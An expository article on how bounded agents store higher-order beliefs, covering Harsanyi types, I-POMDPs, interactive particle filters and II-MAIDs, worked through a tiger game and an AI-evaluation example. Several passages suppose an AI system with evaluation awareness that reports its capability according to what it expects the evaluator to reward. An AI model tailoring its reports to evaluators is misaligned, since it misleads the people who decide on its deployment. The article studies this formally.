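# How Bounded AI Agents Can Represent Beliefs About Other Agents' Beliefs

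## Beliefs about beliefs and an evaluation example

An agent that deals with others often has to predict what they will do, which depends on what they believe. A belief about someone else's beliefs is called a higher-order belief. Game theorists began to model such beliefs in the 1960s to analyse economic, political and military situations in which the parties do not fully know each other's aims or means. Artificial intelligence researchers later adopted these models for software agents that plan in the presence of other agents and, more recently, for interactions between an AI system and the people who test it.

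Suppose a human evaluator has to decide whether to release an AI system. The evaluator's belief about the system's capability is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. The world here includes the rules of the test and what each side stands to gain from it. The system's belief about what the evaluator believes about its capability is a second-order belief, and the evaluator's belief about that second-order belief is a third-order belief. In general, a belief of order k is a belief about another agent's belief of order k−1.

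Each order of belief can affect a decision. A system choosing what to report about itself can use a second-order belief, because a report that contradicts what the evaluator already thinks may backfire. An evaluator who suspects the system of tailoring its reports to the evaluator's views needs a third-order belief to work out how much to discount them.

In this literature, a "belief" is a probability distribution that an agent uses to make choices. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, defined a player's subjective probabilities in terms of the player's own choice behaviour. Under this definition, a program can have beliefs of any order whether or not it has an inner life.

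### Hierarchies, types and common knowledge

An agent's belief hierarchy is the full list of its beliefs of every order, which has no natural end. Harsanyi described it for two players who do not know each other's payoffs. Player 1 has a probability distribution over the payoff functions that player 2 might have. Player 1 also has a distribution over the first-order distributions that player 2 might hold, then one over player 2's possible second-order distributions, and so on. Adding players increases the number of expectations at each order. With n players, each must form n−1 first-order expectations and (n−1)² second-order ones, so in a four-player game each player has 3 first-order, 9 second-order and 27 third-order expectations.

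Harsanyi blamed this "infinite regress" for the slow progress of the theory of games with incomplete information, in which players lack full knowledge of the rules or of each other's payoffs. He granted that mathematicians could define the endless sequence of distributions rigorously, but thought a model containing it would be too cumbersome to work with. He introduced types to eliminate the sequence.

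A type is a label for everything private to an agent that matters to its choice, including its beliefs about the world and about the other agents' types. In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price. A firm's type covers its production costs, its financial resources and how much it knows about its rival. Each firm knows its own type and has a probability distribution over the rival's types. This distribution also captures the firm's higher-order beliefs, so a modeler doesn't have to write them down separately, because each of the rival's types includes beliefs about the first firm's types, which include beliefs in turn.

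Types in this sense usually leave out an agent's computational limits, which matter for bounded agents. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) build an agent's type from its beliefs, available actions, observations, preferences and picture of how the environment works. They acknowledge that processor speed and memory also affect what an agent does, and that a type that included them would predict behaviour better but complicate the model. They left that extension to later work.

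For most of his theory, Harsanyi assumed that all players' beliefs come from a common prior, a single probability distribution over everyone's types. It works like a lottery that draws every player's type at the start. Everyone knows the odds, but each player sees only their own type and conditions on it to work out the chances of the others' types. Under a common prior, two players can disagree only if they have seen different things. This is a strong assumption, and Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not come from a common prior.

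A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Everyone can know a fact without it being common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which each student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows, and all the further levels of knowledge hold immediately.

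How quickly they follow is a little surprising, given how badly people handle nested beliefs in other settings. Kets (2012), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, repeats a well-known sentence about the Watergate affair, concerning what John Dean did not know that Nixon knew that Dean knew that Nixon knew of a burglary. Few readers can say what the sentence claims. Yet two people who make eye contact across a table have no trouble, although this produces just as many levels. (Kets speaks of common belief because beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false.) She borrows an explanation from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that the endless chain lists what follows from the situation, not the steps in anyone's reasoning.

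### Depth, size and computation

Writers who call an agent bounded can mean several things, and a remedy for one kind of bound may do nothing for another.

An agent's depth is the highest order of belief that it represents or uses. An evaluator has depth one if they ask only how capable the system is, and depth three if they also ask what the system expects them to conclude.

A representation's size is the memory it takes up, which doesn't depend on depth alone. Suppose the only unknown is whether a system's capability is high or low. An evaluator's first-order belief is then one number between 0 and 1. The system's second-order belief is a distribution over that number, and without some restriction it takes infinitely many numbers to write down. Rounding the evaluator's probability to the nearest tenth leaves 11 possible values, so the second-order belief becomes a list of 11 probabilities.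 But even if those are also rounded to tenths, there are 184,756 possible lists, and a third-order belief must assign a probability to each one. Memory can therefore run out even at a small depth. For the pair at the table, by contrast, a short description ("we can see each other") covers every order.

An agent can have the whole model in memory and still be unable to compute an answer from it. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) studies an observer who knows the initial situation, watches a sequence of actions and must then decide whether some statement about the agents' beliefs is true. The model consists of possible worlds, with links from each world to the worlds each agent considers possible there. An agent believes a statement if it holds in every world the agent considers possible. To check a nested belief, the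 observer follows these links from world to world, one step for each "believes that".

They proved that this task is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Computer scientists generally expect such problems to have no fast general method. The task is hard partly because an action that the agents cannot fully observe might be one of two events, and each old world then splits into two new ones. Ten such actions turn one world into 1,024, although their description is short. They also found that, for most combinations of features such as the number of agents, keeping those features small does not make the problem easy.

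The theorem is about worst cases. Its proof turns each variable of a logical formula into a separate layer of belief, which is far from an ordinary test with one system and one evaluator. The paper starts from the observation that people reason about other minds every day. But under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, the theorem rules out a general method that is always fast, so a compact model of other agents' beliefs may still be too slow to use.

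Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give a formula that includes all three limits. Their framework, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP), is a planning model whose states include models of the other agents. An ordinary POMDP models a single agent acting over time on imperfect observations. If an agent reasons at level l and considers at most M models of the other agent at each level, solving its problem is like solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. The depth is l, and M determines much of the size. With ten models per level, moving from level 1 to level 3 increases the work from about ten POMDPs to about a thousand, and even one POMDP can be hard to solve.

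Whether an agent with limited depth, memory and computing time can represent the beliefs it needs depends largely on which beliefs could change its action, because it loses nothing by leaving out the others. There are three broad ways to fit the hierarchy into a finite machine. The agent can store its beliefs order by order. It can keep a small set of types that refer to one another and so generate all the orders. Or it can stop at a fixed depth and put at the bottom a level-0 model, which is a simple, non-strategic description of behaviour.

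### A system and an evaluator who disagree about the test

In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) give a small hypothetical example, with illustrative numbers, in which the two sides' beliefs differ. They draw it as a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs that represents a game. An arrow into a decision, called an information link, shows what the agent can see when it decides. Arrows into chance events and payoffs show what those depend on.

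The game starts with a chance event that fixes the AI system's capability, which is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The system observes its capability and reports either "high" or "low". The human evaluator then decides whether to deploy the system. The system's payoff is 1 if the evaluator deploys it and −1 otherwise, regardless of its capability or report.

In the actual game, the evaluator is testing for honesty. An information link runs from the capability to the evaluator's decision, so the evaluator sees both the true capability and the report and can tell whether they match. The evaluator gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying.

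The AI system believes it is in a different game, an evaluation of dangerous capabilities in which the evaluator sees only the report, so there is no information link from the capability to the evaluator's decision. In this game, the evaluator gets 1 for deploying a system with low capability and −5 for deploying one with high capability, whatever the system reports. Not deploying still gives 0. The evaluator's payoffs from deploying compare as follows.

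| True capability | Report | Actual game (honesty test) | Game the AI system believes in (capability test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Low | High | −5 | 1 |
| High | Low | −5 | −5 |
| High | High | 1 | −5 |

The two games are the same for a system that reports "low". They differ for the report "high", which the evaluator rewards in the actual game when it is true. A highly capable system that reports "low" is bad to deploy in both games, but the evaluator can recognise it only in the actual game.

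The example also assumes that the evaluator is right about the game and about the system's mistake, while the system is certain that the test is a capability test and that this is common knowledge between them. The system's first-order belief about the test is false, and so is its second-order belief, that the evaluator has a capability test in mind. But its third-order belief, that the evaluator believes the system expects a capability test, is true, as are its beliefs at every higher order.

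In both games, the system has evaluation awareness, meaning it believes it is being tested. It is right that a human is testing it but wrong about what the test is for.

Foxabbott and colleagues point out that no common prior could have produced these beliefs. The system has the same beliefs whether the honesty test or the capability test is the real one, so it cannot tell the two apart from its private information. For it to be certain of the capability test, a common prior would have to give the honesty test a probability of zero. But the evaluator is certain of the honesty test, and conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero. A model that requires a common prior therefore cannot describe this pair, even though such a disagreement between a tester and a system about a test's purpose is not unusual.

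### How the frameworks number their levels

The main frameworks all count layers of belief, but they start counting at different points, so "level 1" in one paper may be "level 2" in another. Besides belief orders and I-POMDPs, these frameworks include incomplete-information MAIDs (II-MAIDs), which Foxabbott and colleagues use, and level-k models, which economists often use to study how people play games. An II-MAID is a set of MAIDs, each paired with every agent's beliefs about which MAID is true. Foxabbott and colleagues apply "depth" both to the whole model and to a subjective game, meaning the game as one agent pictures it. In a level-k model, a level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player responds as well as possible to level-0 players, and a level-2 player responds to level-1 players.

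| Scheme | Lowest number | What the lowest number stands for | Number for an agent with beliefs up to the second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief order | 1 | A belief about the world | 2 |
| I-POMDP level | 0 | A belief about the physical world only, with other agents' actions treated as noise | 1 |
| II-MAID depth, one agent's subjective game | 0 | A game in which every other agent's policy is fixed | 1 |
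| II-MAID depth, whole model | 0 | A game in which every agent's policy is fixed | 2 |
| Level-k | 0 | Non-strategic behaviour | 2 |

The II-MAID rows differ because the whole model describes the agents' beliefs from outside. An agent that is certain of a subjective game of depth 1 has a belief about another agent's belief, so its own belief is second-order. The whole model also includes the fact that the agent holds this belief, so it has depth 2.

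In the level-k row, levels match belief orders. Kets notes that a player of level k in these models cannot reason about any event of an order above k. Level 0 in an I-POMDP differs from level 0 in a level-k model by more than numbering. A level-0 I-POMDP agent can be a full planner that chooses its best action given its beliefs about the physical world and lacks only a model of other minds, whereas a level-0 player in a level-k model does not optimise at all. The I-POMDP planner is closer to a level-1 player, who optimises while taking others' behaviour as given.

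## Storing and updating beliefs level by level

The most direct way to give an agent higher-order beliefs is to write out each order as a probability distribution over the order below it. Whenever the agent acts or observes something, it updates every distribution.

### How large a written-out belief becomes

The number of possible beliefs grows quickly with each level, as this illustrative calculation (not a published result) shows. In the earlier example, a capability is either high or low, and every agent rounds its probabilities to tenths, so there are 11 possible first-order beliefs. A second-order belief has to cover the capability and the other agent's belief jointly, because the two tend to go together. If the capability is high, for example, an evaluator who has run some tests probably leans towards "high". Two capability levels and 11 possible beliefs make 22 combinations, and there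 are 44,352,165 ways to divide probability among them in tenths. (The earlier count of 184,756 covered only the evaluator's belief and left out the capability.) A third-order belief divides probability, again in tenths, among 88,704,330 combinations, because each of the 44,352,165 second-order beliefs can be paired with either capability level.

| Order | Cells | Possible beliefs | Bits to store one belief |
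|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 22 | 44,352,165 | 25 |
| 3 | 88,704,330 | about 8 × 10^72 | 242 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the one before it, since picking out one of n possibilities takes log₂ n bits.

The number of possible beliefs grows far faster with each level than the description of any single belief, which grows only about tenfold. If probabilities are rounded to tenths, a belief has at most ten non-empty cells. Each cell consists of a world state and a belief of the order below, so a description contains up to ten lower-order descriptions. A tenth-order belief takes about 300 megabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Finer rounding makes descriptions grow faster, and with hundredths the growth factor approaches a hundred per level.

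At moderate depth, an agent can usually store its current belief. It has more difficulty when it needs an answer for every belief it might come to have, or when it has to work out what each agent it imagines would do.

### What an I-POMDP agent stores

The I-POMDP of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi turns the direct method into a complete planning framework. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over interactive states, each pairing a state of the world with a model of the other agent. A model here is anything that maps the other agent's observations so far to probabilities for its next action.

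Some models are subintentional: they predict behaviour without ascribing beliefs or goals to the other agent. The simplest gives every action the same probability. Another, fictitious play, assumes that the other agent draws its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution, which the modeller estimates. A more powerful model is a small machine that switches between a few internal states.

Intentional models are types in Harsanyi's sense. Each combines a belief with a frame, which is everything else in the type. The modeller assumes the other agent picks the best action given its belief and frame.

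Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the levels from the bottom up. A level-0 belief covers only the world. A level-1 belief covers the world and the other agent's level-0 models, so it is second-order. A level-2 belief covers the world and the other agent's models up to level 1, and so on. The choice of what to put at level 0 is separate and also has consequences.

Agents are assumed to be unable to observe or change each other's models directly. An agent can therefore change another's beliefs only by changing something the other can observe, and it has to infer those beliefs from what the other probably saw and did.

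### One update in the tiger game

The standard illustration is a game in which two agents, i and j, face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. At each step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. An agent's payoff is 10 for opening the prize door, -100 for opening the tiger's door and -1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. It also hears either silence or a creak from one of the doors, which indicates the other agent's action with 90% accuracy. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door for the next step. Agent j's actions don't directly affect i's payoff, but after j opens a door, what i has heard so far no longer helps it locate the tiger.

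Suppose i knows everything about j except what j believes, and j has no model of i. Agent j's belief is then a single number q, its probability that the tiger is on the left. Agent i's belief is a distribution over pairs of a tiger location and a value of q. In this setting, the update formula of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi is:

```
B′(s′, q′) = β Σ B(s, q) · P(q, y) · T(s, x, y, s′) · Oⱼ(s′, x, y, v) · τ(q, y, v, q′) · Oᵢ(s′, x, y, u)
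```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s, s′ | The tiger's location before and after the step |
| q, q′ | j's probability that the tiger is on the left, before and after |
| B, B′ | i's probability for each pair of location and q, before and after |
| x, y | i's own action, which it knows, and j's action, which it does not see |
| u, v | What i hears and what j hears |
| P(q, y) | Probability that j takes action y when its belief is q |
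| T(s, x, y, s′) | Probability that the tiger ends up at s′ after these actions |
| Oⱼ(s′, x, y, v) | Probability that j hears v |
| τ(q, y, v, q′) | 1 if j's belief moves from q to q′ when it does y and hears v, otherwise 0 |
| Oᵢ(s′, x, y, u) | Probability that i hears u |
| Σ | Sum over all values of s, q, y and v |
| β | A constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1 |

Suppose agent i has no idea where the tiger is and knows that j has no idea either, so q is 0.5. Agent i listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak.

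It first predicts j's action by solving j's own planning problem. An agent with even odds should listen, so P gives listening a probability of 1. (If several actions were equally good, P would split the probability evenly among them.) With both agents listening, the tiger stays where it is.

Next, i considers what j may have heard and updates its estimate of j's belief. j's probability that the tiger is on the left has risen to 0.85 if j heard a growl from the left, or fallen to 0.15 if j heard one from the right. If the tiger is on the left, j heard the left growl with probability 0.85, so i gives the combination "tiger on the left, j at 0.85" a probability of 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425.

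Finally, i multiplies the probability of each combination by the probability of what i heard given that combination, then rescales the results to sum to 1 to get its new belief. A growl from the left with no creak has a probability of 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right.

| Tiger | j's probability for "left" | Before i's own growl counts | After |
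|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Agent i now thinks the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, just as it would if it were alone. Adding the two rows in which j assigns 0.85 to the left gives 0.745, so i thinks that j probably also favors the left, although i can't observe the growl that j heard.

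The new belief contains everything in i's past observations that matters for i's future choices. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that this holds for I-POMDPs in general, as it does for ordinary POMDPs, so an agent that keeps the nested belief can discard its history.

They also show how much the extra layer helps in this game by comparing i with a planner that treats j as background noise, with fixed probabilities of 0.1 for opening each door and 0.8 for listening. If i starts out knowing nothing about q and hears one growl from the left, it predicts that with two steps to go, j will listen with probability 0.966, open the right door with probability 0.025 and open the left door with probability 0.009. These better predictions don't help an agent that plans only one step ahead. They help with two steps, but only because i accounts for how many steps j has left. Tracking j's beliefs starts to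 help at three steps. For example, when i hears a creak, it infers that j has probably opened a door and so moved the tiger. Agent i then drops even a strong belief about the tiger, expects j to listen for the next two steps, and can act on two fresh growls from the same side.

### What the computation costs

Most of the computation goes into the factor P. To predict what j would do at a given q, agent i has to solve j's planning problem for that q. If j also models i, each of j's problems contains further problems for the versions of i that j considers possible, and so on down to level 0. The number of single-agent problems therefore grows as M^l, with M models per level and l levels.

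Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that solving an I-POMDP is PSPACE-hard when the agent plans for a finite number of steps, so it is at least as hard as the belief-checking task that van de Pol and colleagues studied. With an unlimited number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Both results already hold for a single agent with no one else to model, but nesting multiplies the number of times an agent faces these difficulties. The solution can still be approximated if the agent discounts future rewards and the nesting is finite. The usual method improves the solution in repeated passes, each of which multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor.

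Without rounding to tenths, j's level-0 belief in the tiger game can be any number between 0 and 1. Agent i's level-1 belief is then a pair of curves over that range, one for each location of the tiger, and a level-2 belief is a distribution over pairs of curves. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, argue that beliefs of level 2 and above (third-order beliefs and higher) are in general only partial recursive functions. A program that computes such a belief fails to return a probability for some of the lower-level beliefs it should cover.

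Their reason is that the curves can have any shape. Even if every curve is a polynomial, it can be of any degree, so no fixed number of coefficients is enough to describe them all. The earlier paper makes the related observation that there are uncountably many types but only countably many programs, so many types match no program.

An agent can still use some third-order beliefs. The same paper computes with some, including one that is easy to write down, in which i gives even odds to two particular level-1 beliefs that j might have. But an agent cannot have a format that covers every conceivable belief at these levels, and Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz suggest limiting the number of parameters. Rounding to tenths is a crude way to do that.

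### Sampling a few possibilities

An agent can make its beliefs easier to store and update by keeping a sample of the possibilities instead of the whole distribution. A particle filter, a common tool in robotics, represents a belief as a set of guesses about the state of the world, called particles. If 85 out of 100 particles have the tiger on the left, the agent believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. After each action, the filter simulates the action's effect on every particle, weights each one by how likely it makes the new observation, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights.

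Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's interactive particle filter extends this to nested beliefs. Each particle contains a state of the world and a model of the other agent, and at level 2 and above, the belief inside that model is itself a set of particles. The earlier belief expressed in tenths had the same form, with ten particles at each level.

They work through the tiger game with two particles, one for each location of the tiger, both with j's belief at 0.5. The filter solves j's problem, finds that j listens, and splits each particle in two according to what j may hear. It then weights the four results. The one with the tiger on the left and j's belief at 0.85 gets 0.85 × 0.765, or about 0.65. After rescaling, the two particles with the tiger on the left have 0.85 of the weight, which is the exact answer. But the filter then draws two new particles, and two particles can only express probabilities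 of 0, 0.5 and 1, so an accurate belief needs many more.

The particle filter is much faster than a grid method at level 1. On a Pentium IV, updating a level-1 belief in the tiger game took a third of a second with 1,000 particles, against 85 seconds for a method that lays an evenly spaced grid of 1,000 points over the possible beliefs. At level 2, the filter took almost 12 minutes and the grid method took 77 minutes. Newer processors would shorten these times, but the increase from one level to the next would still be steep. Each of the 1,000 particles at level 2 contains another 1,000, and the filter took about 2,000 times as long as at level 1. With K other agents and N particles per level, the number of models to solve at level l is on the order of (KN)^l, which still grows exponentially with the level.

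A larger test had similar results. A drone searched nine sectors for a target that could move, which gave 36 possible states of the world. A level-1 update with 1,000 particles took about 5 seconds on a faster processor. At level 2, the filter took 11 minutes with only 200 particles, and the grid method could not run.

Sampling also makes the agent less certain how large its errors are. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz derive a limit on how much reward an agent can lose through sampling, but only for level 1. In the tiger game with 100 particles and two steps of planning, the limit was 64.73, while the worst loss they observed was 5.61. They found no useful limit at higher levels, where j's belief is also only a sample and a slight error in it can change the action that i predicts for j from the best one to the worst. Sampling i's own belief more carefully doesn't help when j's belief is near a point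 where the predicted action changes.

A small sample can also miss rare possibilities. If the filter drew one growl at random for each imagined j, the sample might contain no j that heard the less likely growl. The published version avoids this by keeping a particle for every possible observation, which temporarily enlarges the set, and then reducing the number of particles.

### Keeping only what predicts behaviour

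Agent i models j mainly to predict what j will do, so it can treat two models as one if they always lead to the same behaviour. In the tiger game with one step left, j opens the left door if q is below 0.1, opens the right door if q is above 0.9, and otherwise listens. To predict j's next action, i can therefore sort the infinitely many values of q into three groups.

When more steps remain, agents in the same group must share a whole plan, not just a next action. Suppose one agent assigns probability 0.5 to the tiger being on the left, and another assigns 0.85. Both listen now. If each then hears a growl from the left, the first moves to 0.85 and does not yet open a door, while the second moves to about 0.97 and opens the right-hand door (ignoring the chance that someone has moved the tiger in the meantime). Agent i therefore has to put them in separate groups, although their next actions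 are the same.

Merging models in this way keeps everything i needs to predict j. However, i has to solve the models to find out which are equivalent, as Sonu and Doshi (2012) point out in *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs*. Merging therefore saves memory and later work, but not the first round of computation. It would also fail an agent that cares about beliefs for their own sake. For example, a teacher who wants pupils to understand the answer needs to distinguish between two who write the same thing for different reasons. I-POMDPs allow for such preferences, though Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expect that agents' preferences will usually depend only on the state of the world.

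Sonu and Doshi replace j's possible models with a finite state controller, a small machine with a fixed number of nodes. Each node stands for an action or a random choice among actions, and each observation leads to another node. In the tiger game, the procedure starts with three nodes for j, one per action. Combined with the two tiger locations, they make six interactive states instead of infinitely many. Agent i then has to track only which node j is at, instead of what j believes.

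The method first improves the controller at the bottom level, then the one above it, and so on up to i's own. It keeps the size of each controller fixed and replaces a node only when a better one is available. It can get stuck when no single replacement helps, even though a quite different controller would do better. Adding a node sometimes solves this. Agent i loses some accuracy about j, because the few nodes have to represent every belief j might have and are not guaranteed to describe the best behaviour for each.

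*Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) simplifies further with a framework called I-POMDP Lite. Agent i is unsure about the state of the world but predicts j's actions as if j could see everything and thought that i could too. Agent j's predicted action then depends only on the state of the world, so i needs no beliefs about j's beliefs. The number of problems to solve grows in proportion to the depth of reasoning and doesn't depend on how many beliefs j might have. At the framework's level 3, there are five lower-level problems, two for i and three for j.

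They support this with a theorem about level 0. If j is almost certain of the true state, and both its observations and the results of its actions are almost certain too, then treating j as all-seeing changes the value of its options only slightly. The tiger game does not meet that condition because its growls are unreliable. An all-seeing j would never listen and would go straight for the prize at every step, so i would expect the tiger to move constantly. I-POMDP Lite also cannot represent a mistaken agent, such as the AI system that takes an honesty test for a capability test. Hoang and Low report better and more robust results than earlier methods in a series of games. Their approach makes sense where the other agent sees well, but it leaves out the beliefs that matter when that agent sees badly.

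### Fewer numbers, or no nesting at all

A short study by Tasha Kim in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) drops explicit nesting to cope with larger groups. It represents the beliefs of a whole group as one point in a three-dimensional space. Each agent's belief moves towards those of a few neighbours and towards what the agent itself observes, while a further term preserves some diversity. In preliminary tests with up to 40 agents, the time per update grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. With 40 agents, updates were 17 times faster than with a method that used two layers of nesting. In a task with deliberately misleading observations, 95% of the agents ended up with the right answer, compared with 76% when agents simply averaged their beliefs.

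But simple averaging was faster still and did as well in a cooperative search task, although each success rate comes from only ten runs. More importantly, Kim's method covers only first-order beliefs. In the search task, agents send their belief distributions to their neighbours, so they don't have to infer each other's beliefs. That makes the problem easier than the one I-POMDPs address, where beliefs are private.

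An agent can keep the levels and store each one compactly. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses recursive agents of this kind as opponents for language models in a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose one of two options. The seeker wins if the choices match, and otherwise the hider wins. An agent of order 0 learns how its opponent tends to choose. An agent of order 1 treats its opponent as a learner of order 0, and an agent of order 2 also considers opponents of order 1. An agent's complete state takes 2 numbers at order 0, 13 at order 1 and 37 at order 2.

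These counts grow much more slowly than the tenfold rate in the example with tenths because the agents store only averages, variances and weights for the orders their opponent might have, rather than arbitrary distributions. One average and one variance can't show, for instance, that a distribution has two separate peaks, so the saving depends on the assumption that such shapes don't matter much.

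Someone watching an agent may see even less than this, perhaps only the probability it currently assigns to the opponent choosing a given option. Xie and colleagues show that this probability may not be enough to compute the agent's next belief. They constructed pairs of internal states that give the same probability but change differently after the next round.

The tiger game shows how this can happen. Suppose i puts the tiger on the left with probability 0.85 and there is one step to go. How that probability changes depends on what i believes about j. If i thinks j's probability is 0.5, it expects j to listen and the tiger to stay put, so its own probability stays at 0.85 until the next growl. If i is sure that j's probability is 0.97, it expects j to open a door and the tiger to move at random, so its own probability drops to 0.5.

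The missing information can sometimes be recovered. Xie and colleagues reconstructed the agent's beliefs almost exactly by replaying a game from the start with the correct rules and starting values. If an observer doesn't know the rules or the starting values, several internal states could fit the same sequence of moves.

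## Finite models that generate endless levels of belief

An agent that stores each order of belief separately needs more memory for every order it adds. It can avoid this by storing types that refer to one another, as Harsanyi proposed. A finite type model gives each agent a finite set of types, and each type has one probability distribution over states of the world and the other agents' types. These distributions fit in a fixed-size table, from which an agent can compute a belief of any order.

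### Unrolling a small model

Suppose the evaluator runs a private test on an AI system whose capability is high with probability 0.4 and low otherwise. The test raises an alarm 90% of the time if the capability is high and 40% of the time if it is low. The system knows its own capability but doesn't see the test result, and both sides know all these odds. The evaluator then has two types, one that saw an alarm and one that did not. The system also has two types, one for each capability level. Bayes' rule gives each type's beliefs about the other side's type.

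| Type | Belief about the other agent |
|---|---|
| Evaluator, alarm | High capability 0.6, low capability 0.4 |
| Evaluator, no alarm | High capability 0.1, low capability 0.9 |
| System, high capability | Alarm 0.9, no alarm 0.1 |
| System, low capability | Alarm 0.4, no alarm 0.6 |

A type's distribution usually covers the world and the other agent's type jointly. Here the system's type already determines the capability, so the table doesn't need a separate entry for the world.

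An evaluator who saw an alarm has the first-order belief that the capability is high with probability 0.6. The high-capability system's second-order belief comes from looking up the first-order beliefs of both evaluator types. It assigns probability 0.9 to the evaluator's first-order belief being 0.6, and 0.1 to that belief being 0.1. The low-capability system assigns 0.4 and 0.6 to the same two possibilities. After an alarm, the evaluator's third-order belief assigns 0.6 to the system having the high-capability system's second-order belief and 0.4 to it having the low-capability system's. Each further order takes one more lookup in the same four rows.

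The same table gives averages at any order. The high-capability system expects the evaluator's probability for "high" to be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the low-capability system expects it to be 0.30. After an alarm, the evaluator therefore expects the system's estimate of that probability to be 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.45. Two orders further up, the figure is about 0.41, and it keeps moving towards 0.4, the probability everyone started with, because the private test result matters less at each step.

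Each of these steps uses only the results of the step before, so a hundredth-order average takes about a hundred small calculations and no extra memory. By contrast, a single tenth-order belief written out in tenths took about 300 megabytes.

Types are also easier to use in a decision because a type's belief is a single probability distribution, so an agent can compute an expected payoff with an ordinary weighted sum. Heifetz and Samet, in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, point out that descriptions spelling out every order of belief lack this advantage.

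### Two games that refer to each other

The evaluator and the system in the alarm example agree about what kind of test is under way, but Foxabbott and colleagues designed the II-MAID for agents who may disagree even about that. It consists of a set of agents, a set of subjective MAIDs, and the one subjective MAID that is correct, written S*. They add that S* can also stand for an outside modeller's view of the situation. Each subjective MAID consists of a MAID and, for each agent, a probability distribution over the set of subjective MAIDs, so the members of the set refer to one another, as types do.

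The distributions must meet a coherence condition:

```
P_i^S({S′ : P_i^S′ = P_i^S}) = 1      for every agent i and every S
```

Here P_i^S is agent i's distribution if S is the correct model. The condition requires agent i to give probability 1 to the models in which it has exactly the beliefs it has in S, which means that agents know their own beliefs. Without the condition, an II-MAID could contain an AI system that is certain that a test is a capability test and equally certain that it believes the test is an honesty test.

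Two subjective MAIDs are enough to represent the example in which the evaluator is testing for honesty but the AI system believes it is testing for capability. S^H is the correct MAID.

| Subjective MAID | Game | Human's belief | AI system's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| S^H | Honesty test | Certain of S^H | Certain of S^A |
| S^A | Capability test | Certain of S^A | Certain of S^A |

To read off a belief, start at S^H and make one move for each "believes", going to the model that the agent in question is certain of. For the human:

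- First order: the human's move stays at S^H, so the human believes that this is an honesty test.
- Second order: after the human's move, the AI system's move leads to S^A. The human believes that the system believes this is a capability test.
- Third order: a further move by the human stays at S^A. The human believes that the system believes that the human believes this is a capability test.

The AI system's first move leads to S^A, and every later move stays there, so its beliefs at every order concern a capability test. An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every agent is certain of S*.

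This notation also makes it possible to check for a common prior. If the agents' beliefs come from a common prior p over the subjective MAIDs, then

```
p(S′) = Σ P_i^S(S′) · p(S)      for every S′ and every agent i
```

where the sum runs over all S. An agent's beliefs, averaged over the models in proportion to the prior, have to give back the prior. The AI system gives S^H probability zero in both models, so the equation for the system reads p(S^H) = 0 · p(S^H) + 0 · p(S^A) = 0. The only solution puts all the probability on S^A and rules out the actual situation, so no common prior fits the example.

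The problem arises because the AI system is completely certain. Suppose instead that the system gave S^H probability 0.1 and S^A probability 0.9 in both models. A common prior with the same two probabilities would then satisfy the equation for both agents. The only difference between them would be that the human had learned which test this is. A common prior can therefore describe a system that gives high probability to the wrong purpose for a test, as long as the system has some doubt.

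Common priors are fragile in other ways. The alarm table contains four independent probabilities (0.6, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4), but a prior over the four combinations of capability and test result has only three, because its four probabilities must sum to 1. If only the evaluator's 0.1 changed, to 0.2, no common prior would fit. Foxabbott and colleagues quote a textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir for the claim that situations with a common prior have measure zero among all possible situations, which roughly means that beliefs picked at random would almost never have one. But agents don't pick their beliefs at random, and two agents who learn from a process they both understand will have a common prior, as in the alarm example.

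Game theorists more often draw games as trees, called extensive-form games, in which each branch is an action or a chance event. An existing framework for agents without a common prior used normal-form games, which list the payoffs for each combination of strategies. Foxabbott and colleagues adapt this framework to trees and prove that II-MAIDs are equivalent to the adapted version by showing how to translate each into the other. Strategies in one form correspond to policies in the other, and every agent expects the same payoff from them given its own beliefs. Policies that differ only in situations an agent considers impossible count as the same.

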